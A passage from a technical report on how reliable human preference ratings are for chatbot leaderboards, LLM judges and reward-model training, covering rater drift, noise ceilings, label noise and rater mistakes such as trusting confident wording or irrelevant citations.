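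A change in who votes does not fully explain the rise. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters, identified by internet address, for at least a month and found that they became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote. Adjusting for language, difficulty and conversation length, in case people had started asking harder questions, lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. The data do not include the prompts, so the adjustment could have missed some changes. Other checks gave estimates from about 1 to 2.6 points a month, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The votes also do not show whether people expected more or noticed more flaws.

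Pooling more than a million votes did not remove this change, but it made the change measurable. The votes also gave less information than the same number of independent votes would have, because votes cast in the same week tended to shift together. Accounting for this more than doubled the margin of error.

If a site tested two equally good models, one in January 2024 and the other in August, the second model's share of "both are bad" votes could be about 13 points higher because of the date alone. A developer who trains on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both months would also be mixing two standards. The 2024 evidence suggests that choices between two answers are safer to combine.

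Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 models with many votes, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A site could make the same kind of correction by keeping some old, unchanged models in circulation as a reference.

### When people want different things

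If people have firm and opposite preferences, collecting more votes measures the split more precisely but does not make either answer the right one. The margin of error for an even split is about 22 percentage points with 20 raters and about three with 1,000.

A majority label can hide disagreement among raters. If 52% of people prefer answer A, a vote among 10,000 randomly chosen people will almost always choose A, and so will a second vote. The label is then highly reproducible, even though 48% of people prefer answer B. The winner may also depend on who votes, however many people take part.

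Zhao, Rush and Goyal argue that sites should keep votes on such comparisons, because an even split is evidence that the models perform similarly on that kind of question. This is reasonable for a leaderboard that describes its users' preferences, but a single score for each model still doesn't show which kinds of comparison divide people.

### More raters or more comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget can have several people judge each comparison or collect a single rating for each of many more comparisons. More comparisons usually give a better estimate of how often people prefer one model to another, because a new comparison adds information about a new prompt, while a second rating of the same comparison partly duplicates the first.

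The earlier adjustment for several choices by one person also applies to several ratings of one comparison. With k raters per comparison, it multiplies the variance of the estimated win rate by 1 + (k − 1) × r. The table assumes 1,000 ratings, a reliability of 0.27 and nearly equal models.

| Design | Margin of error for the win rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons, one rater each | 3.1 points |
| 250 comparisons, four raters each | 4.2 points |
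| 100 comparisons, ten raters each | 5.7 points |

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for comparing two classifiers. With a fixed number of error-prone labels, labeling each item once is the best way to find the better classifier. Khetan and Lipton (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, show that for training, labeling more examples once each is better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly, if workers are accurate enough. Riley and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ranking translation systems, after simulating many studies from their translators' ratings.

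The ratings must still come from many people. If one person judges all 1,000 comparisons, the result is a precise estimate of only that person's preferences. The reliability chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab notes that, in general, adding items does not help when the problem is disagreement between raters. Riley and colleagues recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work and having the same rater judge all the systems' translations of a document, so that a rater's leniency does not give one system an advantage.

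Other researchers recommend many more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible on a fixed budget. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, explain much of the conflict by showing that the best design depends on what the researcher wants to measure. They simulated ratings that resembled existing datasets, a model that matched human opinion, and another that was partly random. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two models apart.

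For ratings of toxicity, safety and offensiveness, one or two raters per item worked best when the score depended only on matching the majority vote. When it depended on matching the full split of opinion, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", 80 to 140 raters per item worked best. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

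Using 80 to 140 raters per item is less convincing as practical advice, because those designs had only 500 to 1,000 ratings in total, enough for about six to eight items. That can be enough in a simulation where all items come from one simple distribution, but few developers would evaluate a chatbot on so few prompts. *Forest vs Tree* also reports that the designs with the narrowest margin of error for the same score had only five to seven raters per item.

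The advice to use one rater for majority votes does not always hold either. In their later study of rater identity, Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings instead of simulating them from a formula. For conversations rated for safety, the majority-vote design that needed the fewest ratings had 40 raters per conversation and 5,000 ratings in total, compared with one rater and 1,000 ratings in the earlier simulation. For toxic comments, one rater was still best, but the number of ratings required rose from 500 to 2,500 when the researchers accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of 20 comments.

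The case for collecting mostly one rating per comparison is stronger when the ratings are used to rank chatbots or train a reward model, because new prompts are easy to get and these uses depend on patterns across many comparisons. Several raters per comparison are necessary when each individual result matters, for example when researchers test an LLM judge against majority labels or look for questions that divide people.

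Developers can use one dataset to estimate a win rate fairly precisely and to measure how much people disagree. With 10,000 ratings, they could have one person judge each of 8,000 comparisons and 20 people judge each of another 100, chosen at random. The win rate from the single ratings would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if all 10,000 ratings went to separate comparisons. The other 100 comparisons would show how often people are nearly unanimous and how often they are split.

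## How accurately a model can predict noisy ratings

People are inconsistent, so no reward model or LLM judge can match their choices 100% of the time. But a model that always picks the more popular answer will match raters more often than they match each other. If two raters make the same choice 68% of the time, such a model will match a rater's choice more than 68% of the time. Agreement between raters is therefore not the limit on accuracy that researchers often take it to be.

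### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of tweets in 13 languages, adopts this limit as its main hypothesis. On three of its datasets, an automatic classifier came close to the level of agreement between annotators. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out that a better classifier could exceed that level.

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, two randomly chosen raters agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A matches a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time. Two raters agree less often because either of them might choose B.

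More generally, let p be the share of raters who choose the more popular answer in a comparison. Two raters then agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The noise ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of p over its comparisons. Average agreement, A, does not fix this number, because the ceiling also depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. But A does set limits:

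A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because p − a equals (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative. This difference is zero only when raters are unanimous or evenly split, so the ceiling equals A only if that is true of every comparison. The ceiling reaches the upper limit if every comparison divides raters in the same proportion. Any variation in that proportion puts the ceiling below the upper limit, because a square root grows more slowly as the number under it increases.

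| Agreement between two raters | Example | Ceiling for predicting a new rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Anthropic's 2022 data | 63–75% |
| 73% | OpenAI's 2020 summaries | 73–84% |
| 82% | SciArena's academics | 82–90% |

For example, two raters would agree 63% of the time if all raters were unanimous on 26% of comparisons and chose at random on the other 74%. No model could then predict individual ratings with more than 63% accuracy. Two raters would also agree 63% of the time if every comparison split raters about 75 to 25, but a model could then reach 75% accuracy.

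On the kappa scale, the upper limit on a model's agreement with a person is the square root of the agreement between two people. If two people agree with a kappa of 0.36, a model can reach a kappa of up to 0.60 with a person, so the usual claim that agreement between raters is the limit can greatly understate what is possible. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites a 2022 simulation study on this point by Richie, Grover and Tsui, titled "Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance".

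### What the model has to predict

The highest possible accuracy also depends on whose choice the model is predicting. The table shows this limit when 80% of choices favor answer A, either because raters have firm but different tastes or because they all waver between the two answers.

| Target | 80% of raters always choose A, 20% always choose B | Every rater chooses A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
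| A new rater's choice | 80% | 80% |
| A known rater's next choice | 100% | 80% |
| The majority label from five new raters | 94% | 94% |

A model can predict a known rater's choices more accurately than a stranger's only if raters differ in lasting ways. The limits on predicting a known rater come from the same formula, with test-retest agreement in place of agreement between raters. SciArena's academics repeated 94% of their choices, so a model that always predicted each academic's usual choice would be right 94% to 97% of the time. For the chatbot users who repeated 68% of their choices, the range is 68% to 80%.

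For example, in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), researchers trained models to tell normal recordings of brain activity from abnormal ones. In earlier studies, experts reading such recordings agreed 82% to 88% of the time, but this did not limit the models' accuracy on one widely used dataset. The researchers attribute this to one team having labeled the dataset, so a model could learn that team's judgment.

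When raters waver, models can score highest on majority labels, because voting removes some of the noise. A model can also beat the average person on these labels. In the example above, a sixth rater would match the majority of the other five 77% of the time, while a model that always names A would match it 94% of the time. A model that "outperforms humans" on majority labels may therefore only be better than individuals at guessing what most people will say.

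### Ceilings for graphic design

Two recent studies published ceilings on prediction accuracy for their own data. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs by four image models. They worked in two groups of five, which judged nine criteria between them, such as color harmony and typography. Everyone in a group judged the same pairs. Across 4,320 pairs, the five designers split 5–0 on 17.3%, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

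Zhu and colleagues calculated one ceiling as the average share of designers who voted with the majority:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 ≈ 0.741

They calculated another, 0.767, by assuming that a perfect model would get every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guess on the 3–2 pairs.

Neither method works when the votes contain little information. If all five designers flipped coins, both calculations would give a ceiling of 69%, although no model can predict a coin flip more than half the time. The 0.741 figure is also too high as a measure of one designer's accuracy, because each designer's vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. Comparing each designer with the majority of the other four, and counting a 2–2 tie as half a match, gives about 60%.

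Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' choices, and it reached 61.1% accuracy. They describe this as approaching a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%, but the model is already about as accurate as a single designer. None of the nine existing models they tested scored above 54.3%.

The vote counts allow a better estimate of the ceiling. Two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs, which puts the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting a new designer's choice somewhere between 58% and 69%. The ceiling would be 58% only if designers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. That is unlikely, because it would have produced 5–0 votes on about 20% of pairs, and the actual share was 17%. The vote pattern narrows the range to about 63–69%. For predicting the majority choice of five designers, the ceiling is roughly 70% to 83%. The published ceilings fall inside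 that range, and the trained model is still at least nine points below the ceiling.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the designers did not belong to camps with opposite tastes, so one shared model should be enough, but their evidence for this is weak. They found that the majority votes rarely formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random votes would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts, and the designers produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. However, votes can be free of cycles even when there are opposing camps. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and two rank them D, C, B, A, the majority vote gives the ranking of the three, with no cycle.

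### Ceilings for travel plans

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, started from the agreement rate instead. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of AI-written itineraries, choosing one plan or saying that neither was good enough. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time. Qu and colleagues assumed that each pair has a correct answer, that every expert finds it with the same probability r, and that mistakes fall equally on the other two options. Then

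agreement = r² + (1 − r)² / 2

and r is 83.9%, which they call the human reliability ceiling. This is the upper end of the possible range. If experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on others, the ceiling could be as low as 72%.

Qu and colleagues checked their formula by predicting how often all three experts would agree. It gave about 59%, and they observed 59.0%. This is a weak test because if pairs of experts agree 71.69% of the time, all three must agree on at least 57.5% of itinerary pairs. Any agreement above that minimum depends only on how often the experts choose three different options.

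Qu and colleagues then used the formula to adjust the agreement rate of their automatic evaluator, which rates itineraries on qualities such as pacing and budget. The evaluator matched the experts 60.3% of the time, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. The researchers estimate that it would match the correct answer 68.9% of the time, or 82% of the human ceiling.

That adjustment is too generous. The 60.3% is agreement with majority labels, but the adjustment treats it as agreement with a single expert, whose labels are noisier and need more correction. Under the same assumptions, the evaluator would match the correct answer about 62% of the time. The "82% of the ceiling" is also misleading, because guessing does not score zero. By the same calculation, an evaluator that matched only half of the labels would reach 66% of the ceiling.

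### A reward model compared with users' consistency

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which chatbot users repeated 68% of their choices, also tested a reward model. The researchers used a language model to examine users' choices and propose features that might explain them, such as the length of an answer or whether it made unwarranted assumptions about the user. A simple statistical model then learned how much weight to give each feature. It correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 comparisons in which users had called one answer "much better". Each prediction was for a user whose choices had been left out of its training data.

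*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which users repeated such choices. By the formula above, that repeat rate allows a ceiling of 74% to 85%, so the model may have had more room to improve than the comparison might suggest.

The ceiling could be higher still. Switching to a tie lowered the repeat rate, but the model never had to predict ties. The researchers also selected comparisons by the strength of the first choice and not the second, so the first choices may be more reliable than the ones people made three days later. If 90% of the first choices and 80% of the later ones matched the user's usual preference, the repeat rate would be 74% and the ceiling would be 90%.

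Reaching 85% or 90%, however, would require a model fitted to each user's tastes, and this one was trained on data from other people. The repeat rate is also uncertain because it comes from only ten people. If the true rate is between 60% and 84%, the ceiling could be from 60% to 91%. The 72.8% also has a margin of error of about five points. These data therefore can't show whether the model is near its limit.

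Some choices seem to be more predictable than others. The model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident. That would happen if users had firm preferences on some comparisons and guessed on others, and the model could partly distinguish the two.

A ceiling is also hard to interpret without a sensible lower benchmark. The best LLM judge in the study scored 59.6%, and always choosing the answer written without personal information scored 55.0%. A stronger benchmark takes into account which language model wrote the answers. Users mostly preferred the personalized answer when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and the non-personalized one when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Choosing answers by this pattern would be right on 187 of the 291 comparisons, or 64%. The reward model scored about nine points higher than that, and the LLM judges scored lower.

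### LLM judges on SciArena votes

The gap is much larger in SciArena-Eval, a test that Zhao and colleagues built from votes on their site. It contains 2,000 votes, 500 from each of four fields, and leaves out ties. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes. GPT-5 matched 63.2% at high reasoning effort and 60.6% at medium, and the weakest models scored below 58%.

SciArena's experts agreed with each other on 82% of comparisons, so an ideal judge could match a new expert's vote 82% to 90% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. Noise in the votes therefore explains only part of why o3 scored 65.1%. If every comparison split experts 90 to 10, that score would mean o3 picked the majority's answer on 69% of comparisons. If experts were unanimous on 64% of comparisons and guessed on the rest, it would mean o3 picked the experts' answer on 74% of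 the unanimous ones. In both cases, o3 would often be wrong where experts have a clear preference.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. In some of the experts' disagreements, one expert chose a tie and the other picked a winner. Leaving ties out, as SciArena-Eval does, would probably raise the experts' agreement to about 90% and widen the gap. The test may also include votes from untrained members of the public. Noisier votes would lower the highest accuracy a model could reach, but they would have to be much noisier to bring it close to 65%.

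Judges may also have scored poorly because they saw only the question and the answers, while an academic could check a cited paper. The newest judge in the test, GPT-5, came out in 2025, so current models may do better.

### How disagreement can make a judge look better

A model judge's mistakes can be harder to see in a noisy dataset. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the comparisons where people are unanimous and guesses on the rest, where people are evenly split. If half of the comparisons are unanimous, two people agree 75% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 65% of the time. If only 10% are unanimous, two people agree 55% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 53% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, even though the judge is equally accurate on the unanimous comparisons in both datasets.

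*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in models of the time. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet label a dataset in which five people had already labeled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then compared agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, at different levels of human consensus.

| Items | Share of dataset | Two people | Majority of people and majority of Sonnet's answers |
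|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, Sonnet seemed to agree with people slightly better than they agreed with one another. But it gave the wrong label to 11% of the items on which all five people agreed, and its advantage came from the disputed items. Part of that advantage exists because Sonnet was compared with a majority, but people were compared with other individuals. Even random labels can seem to beat people on disputed items, because two people who choose opposite labels have zero agreement, while a coin flip matches either of them half the time.

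Elangovan and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with a small set of human preference ratings from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots. When their results for three pairs of models are combined, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 39 of the 59 comparisons where people disagreed (66%), about as often as two people agreed with each other on them (68%). On the 51 comparisons where people were unanimous, GPT-4 matched them 40 times (78%).

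Some of the gap between 78% and 100% comes from selecting comparisons on which people happened to agree. If 80% of people prefer the same answer in every comparison, three raters will be unanimous on about half of them, but a fourth rater will match their verdict only 79% of the time. If that were the case, GPT-4 did about as well as another person would have. A fair test would hold back one rater, find the comparisons on which the others agree, and check whether the judge or the held-back rater matches them more often.

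### What random noise does to training

Noise in the ratings used to test a reward model puts a ceiling on its score, but a model can still learn the more popular answer from noisy training ratings, given enough of them. As on a leaderboard, random reversals shrink that answer's lead without overturning it. If each rating has a probability e, below 50%, of being reversed, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many ratings to detect it. A 3% reversal rate, like that of SciArena's academics, requires about 13% more ratings. A rate of 20% requires 2.8 times as many, and 30% requires more than six times as many.

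To measure the effect of label noise, Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in 160,800 training comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data. Wu then trained reward models on each version, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and tested them all on the same 8,552 original comparisons.

Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% reversed. But the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma, and warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage.

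A smaller margin can be the correct response to noisier labels, though. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that 95% of raters prefer should score 2.9 points above its rival. If 16% of the labels are randomly reversed, that answer wins only 81% of the recorded votes, and the correct gap falls to 1.4. DeBERTa's margin therefore shrank about as much as it should have. Gemma's shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, perhaps because the larger model was overconfident.

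Halving every score also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Halving can weaken later training, because developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, but a developer can restore the balance by doubling the reward's weight. The models' rankings did change, which is more worrying. With 10% of labels reversed, 11% of DeBERTa's choices differed from those of the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% reversed, 20% did. Accuracy could stay nearly the same because many of these comparisons were probably close and the test labels are also noisy. If raters agree on 63% of comparisons in this dataset, no model could score above 75%.

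Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected answers with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected answers improved on a random answer. At 50% they did not improve at all, because such labels contain no information. The reward models' own scores for the selected answers still rose as the number of candidates grew. This happens with any scoring method, even a random one, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer therefore needs an independent check on the selected answers.

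*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested whether more data still helps when labels are noisy. A large reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 comparisons in place of human raters. In one version the large model's preferred answer always won, and in the other the researchers drew each label at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models on each version, used them to select answers, and scored those answers with the large model.

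With both clean and noisy labels, the quality of the selected answers grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones. Growth on this curve is slow, and about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by 10,000. Noise did not change the shape of the curve, but these fits do not show whether noisy labels produced equally good answers at each number of comparisons. The test also used a single source of preferences and purely random noise, conditions that real raters may not meet.

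### When noise changes what a model learns

Noise changes what a model learns when the errors follow a pattern. In an extreme test, Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. According to Wu, this happens because close comparisons contribute most to what the model learns. That explanation is not fully convincing, because a wrong label on a clear comparison carries the largest penalty in training.

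In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, as in Wu's, the noise fell mainly on close comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula makes reversals most likely there. The noise affected a third of all labels, but the reward models still improved with more data. The important difference is that Aouad and colleagues' labels were random, so a close comparison could go either way, while Wu reversed every close comparison and so trained the model on consistently wrong labels. Real raters who can't decide between two answers are more like the random case. If they guessed on 30% of comparisons, they would reverse only about 15% of the labels.

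Real rating errors can be systematic, however, and more ratings then strengthen the model's bias. If raters who are unsure choose the longer answer, the model learns to prefer length in comparisons where the content doesn't clearly favor either answer.

Errors can also do harm when they are more common on some topics than on others. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the better answer to both a coding question and a legal question, but raters mistakenly record the opposite of their preference 5% of the time on coding and 30% on law. The better answer then gets 86% of the recorded choices on coding and 66% on law, which correspond to score gaps of 1.8 and 0.7. It still scores higher on both questions, but a language model trained on these scores is rewarded almost three times as much for improving its code as for improving its legal advice.

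Even random noise can affect what a model learns when data is limited. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. A model can easily detect length in noisy data, but it needs many more reliable examples to learn what makes an explanation correct. A developer with a fixed number of ratings may get a reward model that relies more on superficial features if those ratings are noisy, even though the raters are no more biased.

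Developers can check whether rating errors are more common in some topics by having raters repeat a sample of comparisons in each topic and measuring how often their choices change. If raters make the same choice 90% of the time on coding but only 60% on law, the developer could collect more legal ratings or adjust the score gaps to account for the difference in reliability.

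## Whether ratings that agree also track quality

A model that predicted people's choices perfectly would also make their mistakes. Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A is a confident yes, with details about the wall's length and history. Answer B is that it probably isn't, because the wall is only a few meters wide. If nine in ten raters believe the myth and always choose A, while the tenth always chooses B, two raters will agree 82% of the time, as often as SciArena's academics did. Each rater will also make the same choice every time, yet 90% of the ratings will be wrong.

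Agreement limits how accurate ratings can be, but high agreement doesn't make them accurate. If each comparison has one correct answer, one way to predict raters' choices is to always name that answer. This prediction is right as often as the raters are, so their accuracy can't exceed the noise ceiling. The same formula gives a lower limit on accuracy, for the case where most raters are wrong.

| Agreement between two raters | Share of ratings that could be correct |
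|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 63% | 25–75% |
| 82% | 10–90% |
| 100% | 0–100% |

Raters who agree 50% of the time must be evenly split on every comparison, so half of their choices are right. If they always agree, they could all be right or all wrong, and researchers need evidence from outside the ratings to find out which.

### Mistakes that many raters share

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how common the target was among the items people labeled. In the two most extreme conditions, combining more people's judgments raised the error rate, which is to be expected when most people are wrong.

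Confident wording can lead many raters to make the same mistake. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides early evidence of this. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
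|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty answers written without a style instruction and less than a tenth of the faulty answers written in an authoritative style. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the error rates they found are uncertain, but for authoritative answers the gap between their rate and the crowdworkers' is too large to be chance. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many apparently didn't.

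The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well. In a related experiment with the same kind of task, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement. But raters can agree that an answer has no errors because they all overlooked the same ones.

Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group to score each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers estimated these effects from the errors that crowdworkers had marked. If crowdworkers missed most factual errors, the estimate would understate how much people care about the errors they notice. The models are from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, though people may still trust a confident answer too readily.

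### Choices compared with known answers

Researchers can measure raters' accuracy directly if they know which answer is better. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built 100 pairs of answers for this purpose. They had GPT-4o mini answer each factual prompt twice, in about five or eight sentences. They then put one to three false names, numbers or dates into one of the answers without changing its style.

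Three annotators without special expertise judged all 100 comparisons. They picked the more accurate answer in about 63% of judgments, picked the less accurate one in 19%, and called a tie in 18%. When they picked a winner, they were right 76.8% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two annotators who both picked a winner would agree about 64% of the time, which is typical of preference studies. If they all overlooked the same false dates, they would agree more often without being any more accurate.

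The researchers suggest that people may have been short of time or tired. An LLM judge based on GPT-4o was right 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% when it could also search the web. With a more detailed prompt, it was right 78% of the time without searching. With 100 comparisons, the differences between the people's 77% and the two higher figures could be due to chance.

Code is easier to check because researchers can run it. For *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,219 pairs of programs with a known winner. They used tests to determine which program worked, a count of processor instructions to determine which was more efficient, and an automatic analyzer to determine which was more secure. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice.

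Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair of programs, but the majority failed to identify the better one in 15.1% to 40.3% of cases, depending on which of three properties they were judging. They did best at judging whether code worked. They never reported low confidence on any property, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the doubtful labels. In one example, all the developers overlooked the same requirement about lower-case letters.

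Some of the apparent errors may not be the developers' fault, because an analyzer can miss a security flaw or report one that doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues also used only pairs with a clear winner, and people might do worse when the difference between the answers is smaller.

In a smaller comparison in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people each judged 12 pairs of answers from assistants that can ask the user clarifying questions, with the relevant background information in front of them. They called a tie in 39 of the 96 comparisons. In 41 of the other 57 (72%, 95% interval 59% to 82%), they preferred the answer that an LLM judge had scored as more correct. This is weaker evidence about the raters' accuracy, because the judge's scores could be wrong.

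Across these studies, people picked the better answer more often than chance but made many mistakes. Some of the choices counted as mistakes may have been deliberate. If the instructions ask which answer is better overall, a rater might notice a wrong date in one answer and still prefer it for its clearer explanation.

### Wrong votes on public sites

Most votes on public sites have no answer key, so researchers have to judge them some other way. The Chatbot Arena paper attributes most of the gap between users and fact-checking experts to users' mistakes. The votes for each model are consistent with this explanation.

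| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Users chose GPT-4-Turbo | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

If GPT-4-Turbo made fewer factual errors than its opponents, users who overlooked errors would vote for it less often than experts did. But users who shared the experts' preferences would produce a similar gap if ordinary inconsistency made them reverse about one choice in ten at random.

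The reviewers of public votes on SciArena judged each vote directly and considered 12 of the 133 (9.0%) wrong. Given the sample size, the true share of wrong votes could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. Zhao and colleagues had drawn 150 votes, but the reviewers set aside 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. If all 17 were wrong, the share would be 19% of the 150 votes.

The review has other limitations. Only one person reviewed each vote. A vote counted as wrong if most reviewers would probably disagree with it, so a mistake that most reviewers share would count as reasonable. Reviewers also had to guess what the user had wanted, so they may have marked some sensible votes as wrong.

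### Citations and length

People may be impressed by an answer's sources without checking them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models that search the web and cite what they find. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley-Terry model to see how each count related to users' votes.

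Users favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.27 for irrelevant citations and 0.29 for supporting ones. At that size, one more unit on the study's normalized scale raises an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

Voters on SciArena, who are mostly researchers asking about scientific papers, behaved differently.

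| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, including contradicting ones |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers penalized bad citations about as much as they rewarded good ones. They may have recognized the papers or checked them more often. But the two sites also had different models, questions and methods of classifying citations, and SciArena removed most formatting from its answers, so the change of sign for irrelevant citations is a safer comparison than the exact sizes of the coefficients.

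These are correlations, so they don't prove that irrelevant citations won votes. Answers with more irrelevant citations may also have covered more of what users wanted to know. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make the claim it accompanies false. Some citations marked irrelevant accompanied inferences that went slightly beyond the source. Researchers could test the effect by adding irrelevant citations to a random half of the answers without changing the text.

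A preference for a visible feature isn't always a bias. On Search Arena, length had less than half its overall effect when users wanted to look up a fact (0.156). This suggests that users partly adjusted their preference for length to the question, since a request for analysis often needs a longer answer. Users also tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. In one example, a question about sports news, the preferred answer cited a news outlet with more recent information than the Wikipedia article cited in the rejected answer.

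### Consistent raters with different standards

Ratings can also be valid when raters hardly agree. In the earlier example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If these qualities are unrelated, any two of these people will agree on which of two answers is better only half the time, giving a kappa of zero, even if each person is always right by their own standard.

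Low agreement limits how well the ratings as a whole can measure any one quality, but each rater can still accurately measure the quality they have in mind. Combining their votes can even reduce accuracy. If a developer wants to know which answer is more informative, the majority of the three raters will be right 75% of the time, while the rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will always be right.

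Since repeat tests miss this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other methods:

- Differential item functioning, a method from psychological testing, looks for questions that otherwise similar people answer differently depending on their group. Applied to preference ratings, it could find that two groups agree on most comparisons but regularly split when one answer is comforting and the other informative.
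- Factor analysis could test whether scores for "helpful" go together with the same other qualities in each group. They might rise with scores for warmth in one group and with scores for detail in another.
- Interviews can reveal how raters understood the instructions.

A simpler check is to ask every rater which answer is more informative, which is more supportive and which is more practical. If they agree on those questions but not on which answer is more helpful, they see the same qualities but weigh them differently. If they also disagree on the narrower questions, different ideas of what "helpful" means can't fully explain their disagreement.

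### Four things a rating could measure

Whether a rating is accurate depends on what the developer takes it to show.

| What the rating is supposed to show | Evidence that would check it |
|---|---|
| Which answer is correct | Test results, reliable sources or experts who check the claims |
| Which answer this user wanted | The user's explanation of the request, repeated choices and later use of the answers |
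| Which answer most users want | Choices by a random sample of users |
| Which answer will benefit the user later | Later results, ideally after assigning users to different models at random |

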